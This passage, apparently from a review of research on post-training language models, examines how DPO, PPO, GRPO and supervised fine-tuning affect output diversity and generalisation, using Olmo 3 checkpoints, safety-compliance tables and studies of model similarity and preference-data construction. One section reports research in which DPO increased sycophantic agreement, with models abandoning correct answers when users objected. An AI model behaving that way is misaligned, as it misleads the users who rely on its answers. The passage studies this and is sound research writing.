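Models trained on engineers' answers tended to explain cooking like engineers, for example by treating vegetables under a roast as protection against burning fat. Even so, the initial win rates on cooking questions suggested almost no loss from the change of domain. When the researchers told the judge to consider whether an answer suited a cooking forum, the win rate of the Llama model trained with DPO on engineering data fell from 61.5% to 57.6%, while that of the model trained on synthetic cooking pairs rose from 75.5% to 79.0%.

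The safety results are weaker evidence about transfer than they seem. After GRPO with a reward model trained on cybercrime pairs, only 39.5% of Llama's answers to requests about violence were safe. But only 43.9% of its answers about cybercrime were safe, so the model had not learned much that could transfer. With a reward model trained on synthetic pairs about violence, the figures were 95.6% for violence and 99.8% for cybercrime. Supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's answers made 95.6% of OLMo's answers about violence safe, but adding DPO on synthetic pairs reduced this to 63.1%. Likelihood displacement could cause such a fall, although the researchers did not test for it.

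### Output diversity and generalisation

In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026) test more directly whether a less varied model also generalises badly. They took a 7-billion-parameter Llama model after supervised fine-tuning on general instructions and trained it with four methods on the same mixture of general and safety preferences. The table shows how often each model complied with harmful requests at a temperature of 1, as judged by a larger Llama model. BeaverTails and DataAdvisor are safety datasets not used in training.

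| Method | Requests like the training data | BeaverTails | DataAdvisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 19.5% | 58.1% | 91.3% |
| Best of 16 | 8.0% | 45.3% | 73.9% |
| DPO | 1.5% | 11.0% | 2.4% |
| PPO | 5.2% | 17.9% | 2.0% |
| KTO | 4.0% | 28.6% | 34.3% |
| ORPO | 8.5% | 41.6% | 45.8% |

Of the four training methods, only ORPO did not reduce variety in meaning compared with the starting model, yet it generalised worst. DPO and PPO reduced variety and generalised best. The methods differed little on a score combining three measures of diversity, so the loss of variety may have been modest. The test also covers only whether a model refuses, which is easier than resisting the disguised requests used to calculate many attack success rates.

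Low output diversity therefore does not consistently accompany poor generalisation in these results. In the summarisation experiments by Karouzos and colleagues, the most varied Llama model they report had the lowest win rate on news of any model in the table. Variety does not seem harmful in itself, though, since with synthetic news pairs GRPO was both more varied than DPO and slightly better on news. Researchers need to measure diversity and generalisation separately, because a model that repeats itself may still handle unfamiliar requests well.

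The best-of-16 results give a small test of the effect of candidate variety. When Janiak and colleagues raised the sampling temperature from 0.1 to 1, the fine-tuned model alone still complied with about 91% of DataAdvisor requests, but the compliance rate with the reward model choosing from 16 responses fell from 88.1% to 73.9%. The more varied sets more often contained a refusal for the reward model to choose, even though individual responses were no safer.

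Even at the higher temperature, 16 responses were often not enough. If every request had the same 8.7% chance of a refusal per response, 77% of the sets would contain at least one refusal. The actual improvement was much smaller, which suggests that the refusals clustered on certain requests, or that the reward model sometimes ranked other responses above them. PPO used the same reward model and brought compliance down to 2.0%, so clustering is the more likely explanation.

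## Where released models lose diversity

Most of the experiments so far trained models to test one method. Some developers publish checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different stages of training, so readers can see when a released model's responses became less varied. These developers also describe how they built their preference data, including what kinds of candidate responses the model learned from.

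### Three training lines from one base model

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, compared 13 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. All of them come from the same base model, along three lines of training:

- Think models reason at length before answering. They go through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. Two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, wrote the roughly 2.3 million answers used for fine-tuning.
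- Instruct models answer directly and go through the same three stages. Their fine-tuning starts from the fine-tuned Think model and uses about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources.
- RL-Zero models skip the first two stages and go straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

The researchers sampled 16 answers to each prompt across 15 tasks, including summaries, code, stories and questions about contested values. They removed the reasoning text and used embeddings to measure how far apart the answers were in meaning. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity, averaged over the tasks.

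| Line | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

Olmo 3 Think and Instruct both lost the most diversity during supervised fine-tuning, before any preference training. At least for Olmo 3, this contradicts the belief that preference training is the main cause of lost diversity. DPO then removed more than a third of Instruct's remaining diversity, reducing it from 62% of the base model's level to 39%.

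Think lost little diversity during DPO, perhaps because it had little left. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that the chosen and rejected responses were both close to what the narrowed model already wrote, which would make the gradients small. Their explanation is doubtful because two Qwen models wrote those responses, and one was far weaker than the other.

After fine-tuning, Instruct has 38% less diversity than the base model. Think's fine-tuning removed 62%, and Instruct's own fine-tuning then restored 24 points. Supervised fine-tuning can therefore increase diversity as well as reduce it. The researchers attribute the increase to Instruct's more varied sources, but note that retraining a model that has already lost diversity may have effects of its own.

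These comparisons show where the losses occur but don't prove what caused them. The two lines differ in the source of the fine-tuning answers, whether those answers included reasoning, the starting model and the pairs used for DPO. The abstract still concludes that data composition determines the collapse, while the results section reports only that the collapse varies with data composition. A direct test would fine-tune the same base model twice on the same prompts, once with answers from two models and once with answers from ten, then apply identical DPO to both versions.

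The RL-Zero models may have stayed varied because training changed them less, so their 93% does not show that reinforcement learning preserves diversity. On GSM8K, the RL-Zero models solved 50% to 61% of problems at the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think.

### What kind of diversity disappeared

The models' answers became more similar in meaning but not in wording. In stories, Think's score on the length-corrected word measure rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the average distance in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The Vendi score estimates how many distinct answers a set of 16 contains, from 1 if all are identical to 16 if they have nothing in common. The average score across tasks fell from about 3.4 for the base model to 1.8 for the finished Think and Instruct models. Think's largest losses were 79% on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and 78%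 on PRISM.

Some of the lost diversity consisted of wrong answers. To separate these from real narrowing, Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity again among correct answers only. Less than 10% of the loss remained on the HumanEval coding test, compared with 57% to 64% in mathematics and 83% on IFEval. Stories have no correct answer, but a judge model preferred those from Think and Instruct to the base model's more than 97% of the time.

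The narrowing reduces the benefit of sampling a model repeatedly. Taking the most common of 16 answers improved the base model's GSM8K result by 24% and Think's by only 0.4%, because Think's 16 answers were nearly always the same. A narrower model may still be able to solve more problems. According to *Olmo 3*, DPO made the Think model's output less random, but the model solved more competition mathematics problems at least once in up to 32 attempts.

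Karouzos and colleagues also made the Think models answer without reasoning, by inserting an empty reasoning section before each answer. Diversity did not recover, apart from small increases on two tasks, and accuracy fell by 8% to 32%. Reasoning before answering therefore does not explain why their answers are similar.

### Simulated populations compared with people

In *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024) examined a different kind of diversity, whether a model can imitate a population whose members think differently. They asked ten open models which colour they most associated with each of 199 words, collecting two answers per word from each of 150 simulated people. If everyone shared the same associations, one person's two answers would differ about as much as two different people's answers. Real people agree with themselves more than with each other,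 and they scored 15.8 on the study's measure of the gap between these two kinds of variation.

In a second task, respondents chose which of two animals, or two politicians, was more similar to a third. A statistical model then estimated the probability that the population held more than one concept of each word. For real people, this probability averaged 43% for animals and 69% for politicians.

To simulate individuals, the researchers either raised the temperature or began the prompt with a description of a person, an unrelated sentence or scrambled words. No model matched people on colours, and only a few unaligned models matched them on similarity. Unrelated and scrambled text increased diversity more than descriptions of people did, so a large part of the added variation was probably noise.

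Five of the ten models were aligned versions, trained on human or AI feedback, and each had an unaligned counterpart. The aligned versions generally scored lower, by about 0.5 on the colour measure and 8 percentage points on the similarity measure, except for the Gemma models in some settings. The difference in colour scores is small compared with the human score of 15.8.

Preference training may not account for all of the difference. Only two of the five pairs differed solely in that the aligned model had a further stage of preference training. The models in the other three pairs shared a base model but also differed in their supervised fine-tuning, the stage at which Olmo 3 lost most of its variety. Murthy and colleagues also had to leave two of the unaligned models out of the colour comparison because of invalid answers.

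### Similar answers from different models

Pooling models that write much the same thing adds less variety than the number of models suggests. The survey of 21 models found this similarity in values. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) looked for it in answers to open-ended requests, such as writing a motto or a product description. The study tested more than 70 models, 25 of them in detail, with 50 answers per model to each of 100 requests.

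The average similarity between two models' answers to the same request ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, where 1 means identical. Answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Some models also shared phrases. For example, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to describe a collection of phone cases. Jiang and colleagues warn that groups of models may not be truly diverse, and suggest shared data or training on each other's output as possible causes.

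Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, reanalysed answers from 43 of the original models. They found that unrelated requests set too low a baseline, because two answers to the same request share a topic and a format even when their ideas differ. Answers with different ideas typically had a similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of such pairs scored above 0.8. An average of 0.75 between two models is therefore weak evidence that they have the same ideas. Part of the effect remained, since pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. Neither study has a usable sample of human answers for comparison.

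Counting ideas directly shows repetition more clearly. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 newer models, and 80.5% compared time to a river, down from 90.2% in answers from the 43 original models. If a developer drew four of the newer answers at random, all four would mention a river about 42% of the time. Time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics tested, and people have long compared it to a river. Many of the less common metaphors came from five models that often gave several metaphors in one answer.

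A varied pool of answers also needs a judge that can recognise when answers are equally good. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers and found that reward models and judge models agreed less with people when the answers were about equally good. A judge may therefore score one of two equally good answers clearly higher, and training would then favour that answer.

### From a model pool to a deliberate gap in quality

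The openly documented Tulu and Olmo models show how one group of developers changed its candidate responses over time. *Tulu 3* used a pool of models to generate responses and GPT-4o to judge them. For prompts reused from fine-tuning, about five-sixths of its pairs came entirely from other models, and the rest included a response from the model being trained. The next project, *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), used outside models ranging from GPT-4o to the 1.7-billion-parameter SmolLM2 and older models such as Falcon 7B. A random draw from a pool this uneven would often have included a weak response.

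For Olmo 3, the developers replaced the pool with newer models and the judge with GPT-4.1, but this did not help. They concluded that nearly all the generators had become too good, which left little meaningful contrast between chosen and rejected responses. They then required exactly two of the four candidates for each prompt to come from a list of weaker models, such as Qwen3-0.6B and the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2. Random draws would have included at least two weak models only about a third of the time. They also always used the worst of the four responses as the rejected one.

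The other half of the data used the delta learning method, with Qwen3-32B writing the chosen response and Qwen3-0.6B the rejected one. *Olmo 3* reports how each kind of data affected a 7-billion-parameter development model:

| Preference data | Average over nine benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | 51.9 |
| OLMo 2 data | 55.5 |
| Newer pool and judge | 55.4 |
| With weaker models added | 56.3 |
| With the worst response also rejected | 57.4 |
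| Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B only | 57.6 |
| Judged and Qwen pairs together | 60.4 |

The newer pool had 22 models from several companies, so having many generators was not enough. The developers restored a difference in quality, which is not the same as a wider range of behaviour. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) reports a similar result for one method of selecting pairs. The average gain was 0.112 with a pool of 30 models and 0.073 with only the 15 smallest, but 0.017 with only the 15 largest.

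*Olmo 3* describes the judged pairs and the Qwen pairs as complementary. The combination beat the Qwen pairs alone by 2.8 points on average, but about 70% of that gain came from one reasoning benchmark, BigBenchHard, where the score rose from 49.5 to 66.9. On six of the nine benchmarks, the scores differed by less than one point.

For the Think models, the developers used only Qwen pairs, because so few open models published their reasoning that a varied pool was hard to assemble. Fine-tuning directly on Qwen3-32B's responses lowered a development model's average from 70.3 to 64.5. Pairing those responses with Qwen3-0.6B's and training with DPO instead raised it to 72.9. But the benefit may depend on the model being trained. When Curci and colleagues used the same two generators for Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, its average rose by only 0.17 points, far less than with judged responses from many models.

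Companies that keep their leading models closed have published some details of this kind. Microsoft's *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) describes a round of DPO in which GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and the model being trained wrote the candidate responses. GPT-4o also judged the responses, including some of its own. Neither Microsoft's report nor Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why*, which mostly concerns single examples, covers the candidate sets behind the newest closed models.

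### A habit passed on by one pair of generators

Relying on one pair of generators can also give the trained model a habit that no individual example shows. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* measured how often a model switched from a correct answer to a wrong one when the user objected to its answer to a factual question. For Olmo 3, the rate was 12% after supervised fine-tuning and 32% after DPO. The training data contained no clear examples of this behaviour, and only 4% of the pairs had more than one turn.

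Qwen3-32B gave in 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B. Training only on pairs from these two generators produced a rate of 35%, while training only on the judged pairs from the larger pool produced less than half of the full increase. Swapping the labels, so that Qwen3-0.6B's responses became the chosen ones, reduced the rate to 0.6%.

The same pattern held for Tulu 3. Its original pool-based DPO slightly lowered the rate, but replacing the responses with pairs from Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B more than doubled it. Across 15 Olmo models trained on different pairs of generators, the ratio between the generators' rates explained 76% of the variation in the trained models' rates.

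This is good evidence for using several generators, since one model's tendencies then have less influence on which responses are chosen. It also limits what a developer can conclude from inspecting the candidates. A behaviour can be missing from every pair and still become more common if it is correlated with other features that distinguish the two generators.

### When a narrower model writes the next candidates

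Diversity loss could compound if a trained model writes the candidates for its own next round. Suppose a model gives one kind of answer 90% of the time and another 10%, and the judge prefers the common kind in 60% of comparisons. If β is 1 and each round uses the previous policy as its reference model, the exact solution multiplies the odds of the common answer by 1.5 every round. After five rounds, the rarer answer appears 1.4% of the time. The share of four-response candidate sets that include it falls from 34% to 6%, so a new judge who preferred it would rarely get to choose it.

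The loop can also run through several developers' models. Two Tulu 2 models wrote candidates for OLMo 2, and OLMo 2 models later wrote candidates for Olmo 3. This doesn't necessarily make the models less diverse at every step. In Olmo 3, the two smaller OLMo 2 models were listed as weak generators, so DPO probably pushed the new model away from many of their responses.

The experiment by Lanchantin and colleagues on invented people is a partial measurement of the feedback loop's effect. When the model kept writing new pairs during ordinary DPO, the share of unique details after training was less than half of what it was with a fixed set of pairs. We would expect this from the feedback loop, but the experiment used a single prompt. Karouzos and colleagues also cite earlier work in which repeated training on generated text gradually removed rare content. That work studied imitation, whereas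 the outcome of preference training also depends on what the judge prefers.

The Olmo 3 checkpoints cover only one pass through training, so they cannot show whether the loop narrows models over several rounds. They do suggest that narrowing is partly reversible, since Instruct's fine-tuning restored about 40% of the diversity that Think's had removed. To measure the loop directly, researchers could train two copies of a model for several rounds and count the distinct answers after each round. The latest policy would generate the candidates for one copy, and a fixed pool of models would generate them for the other.
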